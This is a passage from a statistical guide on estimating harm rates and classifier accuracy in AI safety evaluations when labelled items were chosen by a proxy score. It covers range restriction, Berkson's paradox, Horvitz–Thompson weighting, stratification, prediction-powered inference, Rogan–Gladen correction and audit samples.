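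Choosing the wrong number of responses per prompt (K) does little harm by itself. A budget equal to 12,000 responses covers 1,000 prompts with two responses each, or 800 with five. In a random sample from the population, using five instead of two raises the variance by about 9%, which widens the confidence interval by only 4%. Zhou and colleagues also found that precision changes little around the optimum. On their benchmark, running each problem five times would widen the interval by about 9% even if problems cost a tenth of what they had assumed.

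A larger planning error comes from the sizes of the two parts of the variance. For a standard error of one percentage point with two responses per prompt, a random sample needs 464 prompts. An evaluator using the high-score set's variances would ask for about 1,500, and one using the borderline set's would ask for about 1,400. Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to tell two models apart has the same weakness, since he suggests taking its variances from previous evaluation data. He assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a larger population and calls the between-question variance "a property of the super-population and therefore immutable". The variance is fixed for any one population, but filtering prompts by score produces a different population with a different between-question variance.

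Estimating the within-prompt and between-prompt variance separately requires at least two responses per prompt. To estimate the within-prompt variance from K responses per prompt, the evaluator multiplies each prompt's observed share of harmful responses by its share of harmless ones, scales the product up by K/(K − 1), and averages over prompts. The evaluator then subtracts within/K from the variance of the observed shares to get the between-prompt variance, because each share contains leftover noise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which collects eight responses from each model to each of 200 prompts, gives this relationship for harm: the variance of the prompt averages equals the between-prompt variance plus within/K. In the three-type population with K = 2, skipping the subtraction would overstate the between-prompt variance by 27%. Zhou and colleagues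 regard separating the two variances, more than any gain in precision, as the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark.

The between-prompt share also determines how much an evaluator underestimates the variance by treating all n × K responses as independent. The true variance is larger than the naive figure by a factor of 1 + (K − 1) × share. At five responses per prompt, the population's 65% share makes the correct interval 1.9 times as wide as the naive one. An evaluator who used the borderline set's 32% share would make it only 1.5 times as wide. Zhou and colleagues offer their measured shares so that people running similar tests can make this adjustment without repeating the experiment, which is reasonable only if their problems and the new test's arose in a similar way.

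The same issue affects comparisons between models. When two models answer the same prompts, an evaluator can pair their scores by prompt and subtract them, which removes the variation the models share. If both models had the same p_i on every prompt and gave one response to each, pairing would remove 65% of the variance in the population but only 32% in the borderline set. Pairing is still worth doing in the borderline set, but it helps less than it would in a random set.

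*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) extends this split to paired differences between models, calling the two parts data variance and prediction variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording as another random source of variation, and separates the random sources from fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method. Averaging within one design reduces the variation from random sources but not the effect of a fixed choice. A selection rule seems to belong with the fixed choices, because repeating the selected prompts gives no information about the prompts the rule left out.

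Published within-prompt shares of variance therefore need a description of the prompts used. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports shares of 11% to 34% on a single creative task, and the formula gives no reason to expect similar shares on prompts chosen for being risky.

### Judging a classifier on the items it selected

Checking a classifier by correlating its scores with labels from only the top-scoring 5% of items makes it look worse than it is. A correlation of 0.3 in a normally distributed population falls to about 0.12 within the top 5%. The selected items all have high scores, so their scores vary less and explain less of the variation in the labels, while the noise stays the same. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

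The calculation uses the variances from the start of this section. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores in the selected set divided by that in the population. For the top 5%, u = sqrt(0.138) = 0.37, and

restricted correlation = r × u / sqrt(1 − r² + r² × u²) = 0.111 / 0.960 = 0.116.

Educational psychologists have long known about the problem. When a university admits students with high exam marks, the marks may barely predict who does well among those admitted, leading people to doubt that the exam is useful. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* credits Cyril Burt with exposing this "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century earlier, and notes that studies of admission tests still often report uncorrected figures. The effect also appears in automatic quality measures. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) split a set of speech recordings into four groups by human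 rating, and an automatic quality score correlated less well with the ratings within the groups than across the whole set. This split restricted the range of the human ratings instead of the score, but the algebra is the same with the two variables swapped.

Psychologists also have a correction, usually named after Robert Thorndike. Write r′ for the correlation in the selected set and U for 1/u, the population's standard deviation divided by the selected set's. Then

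corrected correlation = r′ × U / sqrt(1 + r′² × (U² − 1)).

With r′ = 0.116 and U = 2.69, the correction gives 0.30. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains that every such correction needs U, the ratio of standard deviations, and that research on hiring often has to estimate it because nobody recorded the rejected applicants' scores. AI evaluators, by contrast, have the proxy score for every item, so they can compute U exactly.

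The correction increases the sampling error as well as the correlation. If the evaluator had labelled only 200 items from the top 5%, the 95% interval around 0.116 would run from about −0.02 to 0.25. After correction it would run from −0.06 to 0.58, which is too wide to tell whether the classifier is useless or fairly good.

The correction also assumes *linearity* and *constant spread*, which the selected set can't confirm. Linearity means that the average target rises along the same straight line over the whole range of scores, including the part with no labels. Constant spread means that the scatter around that line is the same at every score. The sources disagree about how much violations of these assumptions matter. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* cites research in which corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones even under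 a wide range of violations. *Predictive validities* (2009) objects that researchers rarely test the assumptions, that violations can inflate the result, and that testing organisations prefer corrections that make their tests look better.

Doubts about Thorndike's correction are better founded for harm labels. The reassuring results concern outcomes on a continuous scale, and *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that nobody had studied Thorndike's formulas for yes-or-no outcomes. Such outcomes violate the constant-spread assumption because their variance depends on the rate of harm. The same paper adds that the correction becomes less accurate as the selected share and the true correlation get smaller. Evaluators who use a weak classifier to find rare harms face both problems.

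The correction can move the estimate further from the true correlation. Suppose a crude classifier gives 95% of responses a score of 0, 2.5% a score of 1 and 2.5% a score of 2. Of the responses that score 2, 40% are harmful, and all other responses are harmless. The true correlation between score and harm is 0.56, but an evaluator who labels only the 1s and 2s finds a correlation of 0.50. Because so many scores are zero, the standard deviation of scores is smaller in the population than in the selected set, so the correction lowers the estimate to 0.37. Safety classifiers often give most ordinary text scores near zero, so this case is plausible.

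Range restriction can also make a comparison of two classifiers unfair. Suppose an evaluator uses an old classifier to pick the top 5%, has people label the set, and then tests a new classifier on the same labels. Suppose also that both classifiers' scores have a true correlation of 0.3 with the target and 0.5 with each other. The old classifier's correlation with the target drops to 0.12, as before. For the new classifier, selection reduces the score's covariance with the target from 0.3 by k times the product of the old score's correlations with the new score and with the target, which is 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.13. Dividing the remaining 0.17 by the reduced standard deviations of the new score and the target (0.89 and 0.96) gives a correlation of 0.20.

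The two classifiers are equally good, but the new one appears much better. It would still appear better if its true correlation were only 0.25. Psychologists call the effect on the new classifier *indirect* range restriction, because the selection used a different score that correlates with the new classifier's. A team that keeps labelling the top of its current classifier's ranking, and compares candidate replacements on those labels, could replace the classifier repeatedly without ever improving it.

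### When two scores decide selection together

The same subtraction can turn a correlation negative. Suppose two classifiers' scores are unrelated in the population and the evaluator selects the top 5% by their sum. Each score correlates at 0.71 with the sum, so selection lowers the covariance between the scores from 0 by 0.86 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.43. Dividing the resulting −0.43 by the reduced variance of 0.57 gives a correlation of −0.76 in the selected set. The correlation is negative because a response with a modest score from one classifier is selected only if the other scores it very highly.

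This is *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 with hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have come to hospital for some other reason, perhaps an inflamed gallbladder, so the two conditions can be negatively correlated among patients even if they are unrelated in the general population. In evaluation, the paradox is likely to make two classifiers seem complementary. Scores that correlate at 0.5 in the population correlate at −0.41 among the top 5% by sum. An evaluator might keep paying for both classifiers in the belief that they catch different harms, when they largely agree.

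Selection has an even stronger effect when a response can qualify by either of two routes. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of the 100,000 responses and users report 2,000, independently of the flags. Then 200 responses are both flagged and reported, and the 11,800 that are flagged, reported or both go to reviewers. Across the population, users reported 2% of both flagged and unflagged responses. Among the responses sent for review, they reported 2% of the flagged ones and 100% of the unflagged ones, because unflagged responses are reviewed only if users report them. The correlation between flags and reports is 0 in the population but −0.94 among the responses sent for review.

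The paradox can make a working classifier's flags appear to indicate safety. Suppose 5% of flagged responses are harmful, compared with 1.7% of unflagged ones, so flagged responses are roughly three times as likely to be harmful. Suppose also that 30% of the unflagged responses that users reported are harmful. If the reviewed set contains only the flagged responses and the reported unflagged ones, 5% of its flagged responses and 30% of its unflagged responses are harmful. A new classifier trained on these labels would learn to treat a flag as a sign of safety.

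The evaluator can avoid part of this distortion by recording how each response entered the set. The set includes all 10,000 flagged responses, whether or not a user reported them, so the 5% harm rate and 2% report rate are correct for flagged responses. It includes 1,800 unflagged responses only because users reported them. These don't represent the other 88,200 unflagged responses, so any comparison between flagged and unflagged responses is unreliable without labels from the other 88,200.

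## Correction when every item's selection probability is known

An evaluator could correct the comparison between flagged and unflagged responses by labelling a random sample of the missing 88,200 responses, as long as they record each response's selection probability. Survey statisticians published the formulas for this correction in the 1940s and 1950s. The corrected estimate is right on average, no matter how poorly the score tracks harm.

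### Weighting each label

An evaluator can pay for 2,000 labels from the same 100,000 responses, of which 2,000 are harmful. They draw 1,000 responses at random from the top 5,000 scores and 1,000 from the other 95,000. On average, the reviewers find 50 harmful responses in the top group and 18.4 in the rest, so 3.4% of the labelled responses are harmful, compared with 2% of all responses. But each labelled response from the top group represents 5 responses, and each one from the rest represents 95. Scaling up gives 50 × 5 = 250 harmful responses in the top group and 18.4 × 95 ≈ 1,750 in the rest, for the correct total of 2,000.

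The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, does the same for any selection procedure. Write π_j for the selection probability of item j. Then

estimated mean = (1/N) × sum of Y_j/π_j over the selected items.

This estimator is unbiased. Its sum over selected items equals the sum of R_j × Y_j/π_j over the whole population, because R_j is 1 for selected items and 0 for all others. R_j averages π_j over repeated draws, so the π_j cancel and the estimator averages (1/N) × sum of Y_j, which is the population mean.

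The proof doesn't depend on the score, so a bad classifier can make the estimate noisier but can't shift its average. The proof requires every π_j to be above zero, because an item that can never be selected can't contribute to the sum.

Evaluators often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

estimated mean = sum of Y_j/π_j ÷ sum of 1/π_j.

This *ratio form* helps when the number of selected items is itself random. Suppose a computer flips a weighted coin for each response and happens to select 1,050 responses from the rest instead of the expected 1,000. The weights then add up to 104,750, so under the plain formula the harmful and harmless shares would total 104.75%. The ratio form makes them total 100%. It is slightly biased because its denominator varies from draw to draw, but the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows. For the standard error, the evaluator subtracts the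 estimate from each label, divides by π_j and measures how much the results vary.

Selection probabilities are easy to calculate for score bands but harder for a weighted draw of fixed size, where choosing one item changes the odds for the others. Dobi and colleagues give each item a random key, −log(U_j)/w_j, where w_j is its weight and U_j is a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the m items with the smallest keys. If τ is the largest key they keep, item j is selected with probability about 1 − exp(−w_j × τ). They store τ with each day's sample so that anyone can recover these probabilities later.

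The same weights also give error rates. In the example, an estimated 250 of an estimated 2,000 harmful responses are above the cut-off, so the classifier's recall (the share of harmful responses it catches) is 12.5%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose estimating recall this way for social media platforms, because EU law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. When violations are rare, estimating recall from a simple random sample can be very expensive, and their simulations show that sampling from bands of a trained classifier's score reduces the cost.

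### Dividing the labels between score bands

Drawing a separate random sample from each score band is called *stratified sampling*. Let W_h be the share of the population in band h, n_h the number of labels from that band and S_h the standard deviation of the target within it. The estimate is the sum of W_h times the average label in band h, and

variance of the estimate = sum of W_h² × S_h² / n_h,

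apart from a small reduction for never drawing the same response twice. In the example the rest of the population has a W_h of 0.95, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from there, and the evaluator has spent half of the labels elsewhere. The standard error is 0.41 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have given 0.31.

Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies his rule to model evaluation, giving each band labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For the weak classifier, this means 157 labels from the top band and 1,843 from the rest. The table compares this division with others, and also includes a stronger classifier whose top 5,000 contain 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful responses.

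| Division of 2,000 labels | Standard error, weak classifier | Standard error, strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| In proportion to band size (100 and 1,900) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Equal (1,000 and 1,000) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Neyman (157 and 1,843 if weak, 550 and 1,450 if strong) | 0.31 | 0.19 |

With the strong classifier, 2,000 well-placed labels give an estimate as precise as about 5,400 random ones would. With the weak classifier, even the best division of labels only reduces the standard error from 0.313 to 0.310. But if the evaluator divides the labels equally and then leaves out the weights, the estimate is 1.4 points too high, which is more than three times its standard error.

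The reason is the contrast between r and r² from the previous section, where r is the correlation between harm and being in the top band. Dropping the weights causes a bias proportional to r. Under proportional allocation, using two bands reduces the variance by a fraction r². Meng's identity gave r = 0.049, so r² is 0.0024 and the variance falls by about a quarter of one per cent.

In experiments on image classifiers, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by a model's own predicted accuracy before sampling them for labels. Compared with averaging a simple random sample, this was equivalent to having roughly ten times as many labels on one dataset and about five times as many on another, but it gave no gain on a third.

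Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations, which nobody knows before labelling. Suppose the evaluator labels a pilot of 100 responses from the rest. About one time in six, the pilot will contain no harmful response, the estimated standard deviation will be zero, and the rule will assign no further labels to 95% of the population. A minimum number of labels per band prevents this. *TS-Neyman* instead draws a plausible value for each band's variance at random before each new label, so that a band that has looked harmless in a few labels still gets more. Guessing the standard deviations wrong is less serious. An evaluator who divides the labels as if the weak classifier were the strong one gets a standard error of 0.34.

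Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested these choices on fully human-labelled language-model outputs, so they could compare each procedure's estimate with the result from all the labels. They recommend starting with proportional allocation across score bands. Unequal allocation did better on some datasets, but it increased the error when human labels varied in bands where the automatic score was confident, because those bands got too few labels. Using a pilot to set the allocation also had mixed results. A cautious version reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, and it helped in just one of eight tests on human preference data.

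Besides precision, another reason to favour the top band is to collect harmful responses to study. The equal division finds 68 on average, compared with 40 in a random sample, and an evaluator who wants them may accept a larger standard error.

### Estimating a spread

The weights can also recover the population's variance, which is a property of the responses and doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, unlike the sampling variance above. It needs two weighted averages:

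variance = weighted average of Y² − (weighted average of Y)².

Suppose reviewers grade severity from 0 to 10, giving harmful responses an 8 in the top band and a 4 in the rest, and harmless responses a 0. In the equally divided sample, the weighted average grade is 0.09 and the weighted average of the squared grades is 0.44, so the weighted variance is 0.44 − 0.09² ≈ 0.43, the same as in the population. The unweighted variance is 1.69, about four times too large.

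Weighted averages of the score, the label, their squares and their product are also enough to compute the correlation between score and label in the population. This calculation doesn't need the linearity and constant spread that Thorndike's correction assumes, because the sample includes labels from the whole range of scores.

When the model answers each prompt K times, the weights belong to the prompts, and the previous section's estimators carry over with weighted averages in place of plain ones. If p̂_i is the observed share of harmful responses to prompt i, then

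within = weighted average of K/(K − 1) × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i),

and

between = weighted average of p̂_i² − (weighted average of p̂_i)² − within/K.

The expression inside the within-prompt average is unbiased for each prompt, so weighting it by 1/π_i gives an unbiased estimate of the population figure by the Horvitz–Thompson argument.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 prompts from the previous section's population of never-harmful, half-the-time-harmful and always-harmful prompts. The high-score rule selects 13.2% of them, or 1,320. The evaluator draws 500 prompts from these and 500 from the other 8,680, so the weights are 2.64 for the high-score prompts and 17.36 for the rest. Without the weights, the estimates average 0.031 for within-prompt variance and 0.083 for between-prompt variance. With the weights, they average 0.020 and 0.036, which are the population's values. Weighting brings the within-prompt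 share of the total variance from 27% back to 35%.

These formulas assume that the K labelled responses are a random sample of the model's possible responses to each prompt. If someone generates 50 responses to each prompt and labels only the two highest-scoring ones, the prompt weights can't correct for this second selection.

### Effective sample size and the floor

Kish's effective sample size, which counts only the noise from unequal weights, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the equally divided sample, half the weights are 5 and half are 95, so the 2,000 labels give about as much precision as 100,000²/9,050,000, or about 1,105, random ones. The true figure for estimating the harmful share is 1,192, so the approximation is decent here.

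For the strong classifier, Kish's formula understates the effective sample size. It still gives 1,105 because the weights are the same, but the labels give an estimate as precise as about 4,500 random ones would. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the evaluator having put extra labels where they were most useful.

Dobi and colleagues show that Kish's effective sample size can mislead in both directions. They simulated a population of 300,000 items in which 0.5% violated a policy, drew 10,000 labels at a time, and varied γ, the power to which the risk score enters the sampling weight. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, although Kish's effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4 it fell to 1%, and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though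 a fifth of the labelled items were violations. When they kept γ at 1 and made the risk score much less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased and the interval widened by 63%, but Kish's measure barely changed. The number of violations in the sample did change, so they advise monitoring it too.

The damage at γ = 4 comes from a few items with tiny selection probabilities and enormous weights. If each item enters the sample independently, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

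(1/N²) × sum over the population of Y_j² × (1 − π_j)/π_j.

A harmful response with a selection probability of 0.2 contributes 4 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 999. The largest contributions therefore come from harmful responses to which the classifier gave a low score.

Any floor ε above zero in the sampling weight keeps the estimator unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all possible samples. But an evaluator has only one sample, and a very low floor can make the estimate too variable to be useful. Suppose the floor gives each response outside the top 5,000 a selection probability of 1 in 1,000, so that 95 labels come from there and 1,905 from the top. Each harmful response among the 95 then adds one percentage point to the estimate, and the standard error is 1.3 points. About one sample in six contains no harmful response among the 95. An evaluator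 who draws such a sample will estimate that 0.25% of responses are harmful, with a margin of error of less than 0.1 points, although the true rate is 2%.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator with a judge can run it on everything and use the human labels to correct it. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the harmful responses and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 1,600 + 1,960 = 3,560 of the 100,000, or 3.56%. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) adds the judge's average error in a random sample with human labels:

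estimate = average of J_j over the population + average of (Y_j − J_j) over the labelled sample,

where J_j is 1 if the judge flags response j and 0 if it doesn't. The judge misses 400 harmful responses and wrongly flags 1,960 harmless ones, so the average error is about −1.56 points and the estimate comes to 2%.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that this formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. She thinks the PPI literature hasn't fully acknowledged the debt, though *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the original paper, does identify its estimator of a mean as the difference estimator. The survey version has the advantage of including selection probabilities:

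estimate = average of J_j over the population + (1/N) × sum of (Y_j − J_j)/π_j over the labelled sample.

The right-hand term is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the judge's average error. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses a weighted estimator like this to combine AI predictions with human survey answers. The combined estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, provided they don't depend on which items people labelled. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that predictors are rarely both accurate and independent of the sample in practice. For example, if an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the human labels, the judge's predictions depend on the labelled sample, and the evaluator needs a fresh one.

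PPI's precision depends on the spread of the judge's errors instead of the spread of the labels, so a judge that seems good may not help when harms are rare. With 2,000 random human labels, PPI using the judge above has a standard error of 0.34 points, worse than the 0.31 from averaging the human labels alone. If the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless responses, the standard error would be 0.16. An extension called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance. For the original judge, the best λ is about 0.45, which reduces the standard error to 0.25. Mozer shows that PPI++ too has an older equivalent, the generalised regression estimator.

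Stratifying by score uses much of the same information. Liu and colleagues found that, with ten score bands, the best correction of this kind reduced the average squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in their main tests. Evaluators who have already stratified may reasonably skip the correction.

PPI is biased if the labelled set isn't a random sample and the evaluator leaves out the weights. Suppose people label only the top 5,000 responses. The judge misses 50 of the 250 harmful ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 4,750 harmless ones, so its average error there is −0.90 points, and PPI gives 3.56 − 0.90 = 2.66%. The judge's error rates are the same in the top group as everywhere else, but its average error differs because harmful responses are more common there. Meng's identity applies with Y − J in place of Y, so more labels from the top of the ranking won't remove the bias. Kawano and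 colleagues similarly point out that when labels come from complaints and flags, the judge's errors on those items don't represent its errors in the population. In the equally divided sample, PPI gives 2.3% on average without weights and 2.0% with them.

Applying the same correction to two models can bias the comparison between them. Mozer analyses experiments in which researchers estimate one correction from all their labels and apply it to two groups. Suppose the judge overstates the harm rate by one point for an old model and by three points for a new one. The shared correction cancels when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other, so the new model looks two points worse than it should, however many labels there are. Correcting each model with its own labels removes the bias. Mozer also warns that companies update their language models without notice. If one version judged the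 labelled items and a later version judged the rest, the correction may not fit the later judgments.

### Correcting an imperfect judge

An older method uses r, the fraction of harmful items the judge catches, and f, the fraction of harmless items it flags. Rearranging the label-error formula from the first section to find the true share θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

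θ = (measured share − f)/(r − f).

For the judge above, (3.56% − 2%)/(80% − 2%) is 2%.

The correction requires r and f, which can't be estimated from the judge's verdicts alone. A measured share of 3.56% fits a true share of 2% with this judge, but also a true share of zero with a judge that flags 3.56% of harmless responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore conclude that an evaluator needs a *calibration set* of items with both human labels and judge verdicts. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on its raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. About 95% of intervals contained it when they were calculated with 200 calibration items and allowed for uncertainty in both error rates.

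The calibration set adds noise of its own. When the judge has labelled the whole population, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[(1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the calibration set. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 1,960 and 40. The standard error is then 0.43 points, compared with 0.31 from averaging the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues examined this trade-off on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. For none of the seven judges they tested did the corrected estimate beat a plain average of the human labels. The corrected estimate did win on an easier benchmark. When a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item, their formula implies that at a true share of 2% it must be right more than 98% of the time to beat the human labels.

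If the calibration set is a random sample of the population, PPI++ makes better use of the labels, with a standard error of 0.25. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the calibration set has a different share of harmful items than the population. With the labels from the top 5,000, PPI gave 2.66%. The judge flagged 80% of the harmful responses in that group and 2% of the harmless ones, so Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 2%. In simulations that varied the calibration set's share of correct answers, Lee and colleagues also found that Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased and the PPI estimator didn't.

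This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in the calibration set as it does overall, which is hard to defend when a classifier chose that set. Harmless responses that score highly probably look more like harmful ones, and the judge may also misclassify them more often. Suppose it flags 4% of the harmless responses in the top 5,000, but still 2% of harmless responses overall. An evaluator who calibrates on the top 5,000 will compute (3.56% − 4%)/(80% − 4%), or −0.6%, round it up to zero, and report that the model produces no harmful responses.

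The calibration set therefore has to be a probability sample of the population, and the evaluator has to weight the error rates by 1/π_j as well. In the equally divided sample, the weighted false-alarm rate averages 2% even if the judge does worse on high-scoring text. Dobi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their system, where the relevant error rates are averages over views.

Even a properly drawn calibration set may be too small. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) note that the Rogan–Gladen correction passes on all the noise in the estimated error rates. They propose estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower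 than that of other methods that don't use strata. A version with separate error rates for each band of judge confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best competitor's.

Enriching the calibration set with high-scoring responses can compensate for having few harmful examples when the classifier is strong, but with the weak classifier it makes the corrected estimate less precise. The equally divided sample contains 68 harmful responses, compared with 40 in a random sample, but 18 of them carry seven eighths of the weight. For estimating r, Kish's effective sample size, which accounts only for the noise from the weights, is about 24. The effective number of harmless responses also falls, from 1,960 in a random sample to 1,080. The harmless responses matter more here because uncertainty about f contributes six times as much variance to the corrected estimate as uncertainty about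 r. An evaluator with such a weak classifier would do better to calibrate the judge on 2,000 responses drawn at random.

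## Detection, and estimation when some items could not be selected

The corrections in the previous section work only if every response had some chance of being selected. An evaluator who labelled only the 5,000 highest-scoring responses gave the other 95,000 no chance, and an evaluator who inherited a labelled set may not know how it was chosen. Both have to find out whether their set is biased. They then need either more labels or an assumption about the unlabelled responses.

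### Why the labels can't reveal the bias

The reviewers found 250 harmful responses in the top 5,000, a rate of 5%. If the other 95,000 contain 1,750 harmful responses, as in the running example, the population rate is 2% and the selected set overstates it by a factor of 2.5. If they contain 4,750, the population rate is 5% and there is no bias. If they contain none, the population rate is 0.25% and the selected set overstates it by a factor of 20. The scores and labels in the selected set are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the cases.

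Kawano and colleagues point out that the same is true of any correction, since the labels can't confirm its assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* gives the general rule that correction needs extra information about those who weren't selected. An AI evaluator usually has some of this information. Every response has a classifier score, the selection probabilities may be on record, and the unselected responses are often still in storage.

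### Checks that need no new labels

The easiest check is to compare the scores in the selected set with those in the population. This can reveal an undocumented filter in an inherited set, though the result is obvious for a set cut from the top of the ranking. If the evaluator substitutes the score for the target quantity in Meng's identity, they can compute the data defect correlation for the score exactly, because every item in the population has a score. Comparing the whole distribution can also reveal selection that the average misses, since a set that pools the top and bottom 5% of scores can have the same average as the population.

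A mismatch in scores doesn't show how biased the estimated harm rate is, because that also depends on how well the score tracks harm. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out bias. Suppose the labelled set came from user complaints, and at every score harmful responses were 2.6 times as likely as harmless ones to draw a complaint. If someone then removed items at random within each score until the set's scores matched the population's, about 5% of the set would still be harmful, the same overestimate as in the top 5,000. Chooi's pollsters had a similar problem when they matched respondents to the public on visible traits.

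If the selection probabilities are on record, the evaluator can compute the estimate with and without weights. In the equally divided sample from the previous section, the estimate is 2.0% with weights and 3.4% without, so the selection clearly matters for this target. Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence that selection doesn't matter. If the evaluator draws 1,000 responses at random from only the top 5,000, all the weights are equal, so both estimates are 5% on average and both are wrong. Adding up the weights reveals this mistake, because they total 5,000 instead of the population's 100,000. It won't reveal a filter that ran before anyone counted the population.

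When a set is taken from the top of a ranking, the evaluator can also raise the cut-off and check whether the estimate changes. Suppose 140 of the 250 harmful responses are in the upper half of the set. The harmful share is then 5.6% in the top 2,500 and 5.0% in all 5,000, which suggests that the share would keep falling if the set extended below the original cut-off. Survey researchers reason similarly when they use people who answered only after reminders as a guide to those who never answered. *Global health education in United States anesthesiology residency programs* calls this a "continuum of resistance" model.

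The drift is weak evidence even with 5,000 labels. The selected scores cover such a narrow range that the two halves of the set differ by only 1.2 percentage points, about twice the standard error. Even if the estimate did not drift, it would be weak evidence about lower scores, where the classifier may miss some kinds of content. For example, *Clio* (2024), which describes a system that groups an AI assistant's conversations into clusters, reports that safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content.

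The drift can also be in the wrong direction. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Facebook for estimating how much violating content remains after automatic removal. For many policies, the violating share drops at the very top of the score range because the company has already removed much of the worst content there. Lowering a high cut-off could then raise the estimate, even if content further down the range is mostly harmless.

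### Auditing what the score passed over

An *audit sample* is a random sample of the items not selected by proxy score, labelled to check what was missed. In the running example, 1,750 of the 95,000 unselected responses are harmful, or 1.84%. If reviewers read a random 300 of these 95,000 responses, they will find five or six harmful ones on average. The chance of finding none is 0.9816³⁰⁰, or 0.4%.

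Suppose they find six, which is 2% of the 300. The top 5,000 make up 5% of the population, so

estimated population rate = 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.15%.

Reviewers have read all of the top 5,000, so only the audit adds sampling noise. With six hits, the usual symmetric interval is unreliable, but an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74% to 4.30% for the rate among passed-over items. Multiplying both ends by 0.95 and adding the 0.25% from the top group gives an interval of 0.95% to 4.3% for the population. This interval is wide, but it contains the true 2% and excludes the 5% measured on the selected set.

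The audit also makes the full set of labels a probability sample. Each response in the top 5,000 had a selection probability of 1, and each of the others had a probability of 300/95,000, so the weighted formulas for variances, correlations and error rates all apply.

If reviewers found no harmful responses in an audit of 300, the passed-over rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. At that rate, the 95,000 passed-over responses would include 950 harmful ones, nearly four times the 250 that the classifier caught. Rarer harms need much larger audits. Wei and colleagues give 1 in 1,000 as an example rate of missed violations on a platform, and estimating a rate that low with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 random labels.

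Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in the top group, because nearly every response in an audit is harmless. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless responses as harmful, an audit of 300 will contain about three false hits, compared with five or six real ones. Those hits are also too few to show much about which kinds of harm the classifier misses. *Clio*'s method suits that question better, because it looks for clusters of conversations that seem concerning but that the classifiers seldom flag. In one such cluster, of role-play with sensitive themes, they flagged 31% of conversations. This method can find kinds of harm the classifiers miss, but it can't estimate how much of that harm there is across the population.

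### Two meanings of "false negative rate"

Researchers often call an audit's result the false negative rate, a name people also use for a different quantity. The audit estimates the harmful share of unflagged items, which is the number missed divided by the number unflagged. Recall depends on the share of harmful items missed, which is the number missed divided by all harmful items. In the running example, the first is 1.84% and the second is 87.5%. *Quantifying Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System* (2012), a study of search queries on a file-sharing network, distinguishes the two and explains that the second is hard to sample directly because the relevant queries are few and nobody knows which they are.

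Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, measured how often AI agents reveal private information about their owners on Moltbook, a social network where the agents write the posts. A language model flagged 9,601 of 44,588 posts. Human raters read 361 randomly chosen unflagged posts and found six disclosures. The main text reports a "false negative rate of just 1.7% for non-disclosure posts". That wording is accurate if read closely, but the appendix says the check was meant to assess recall, which six out of 361 does not measure.

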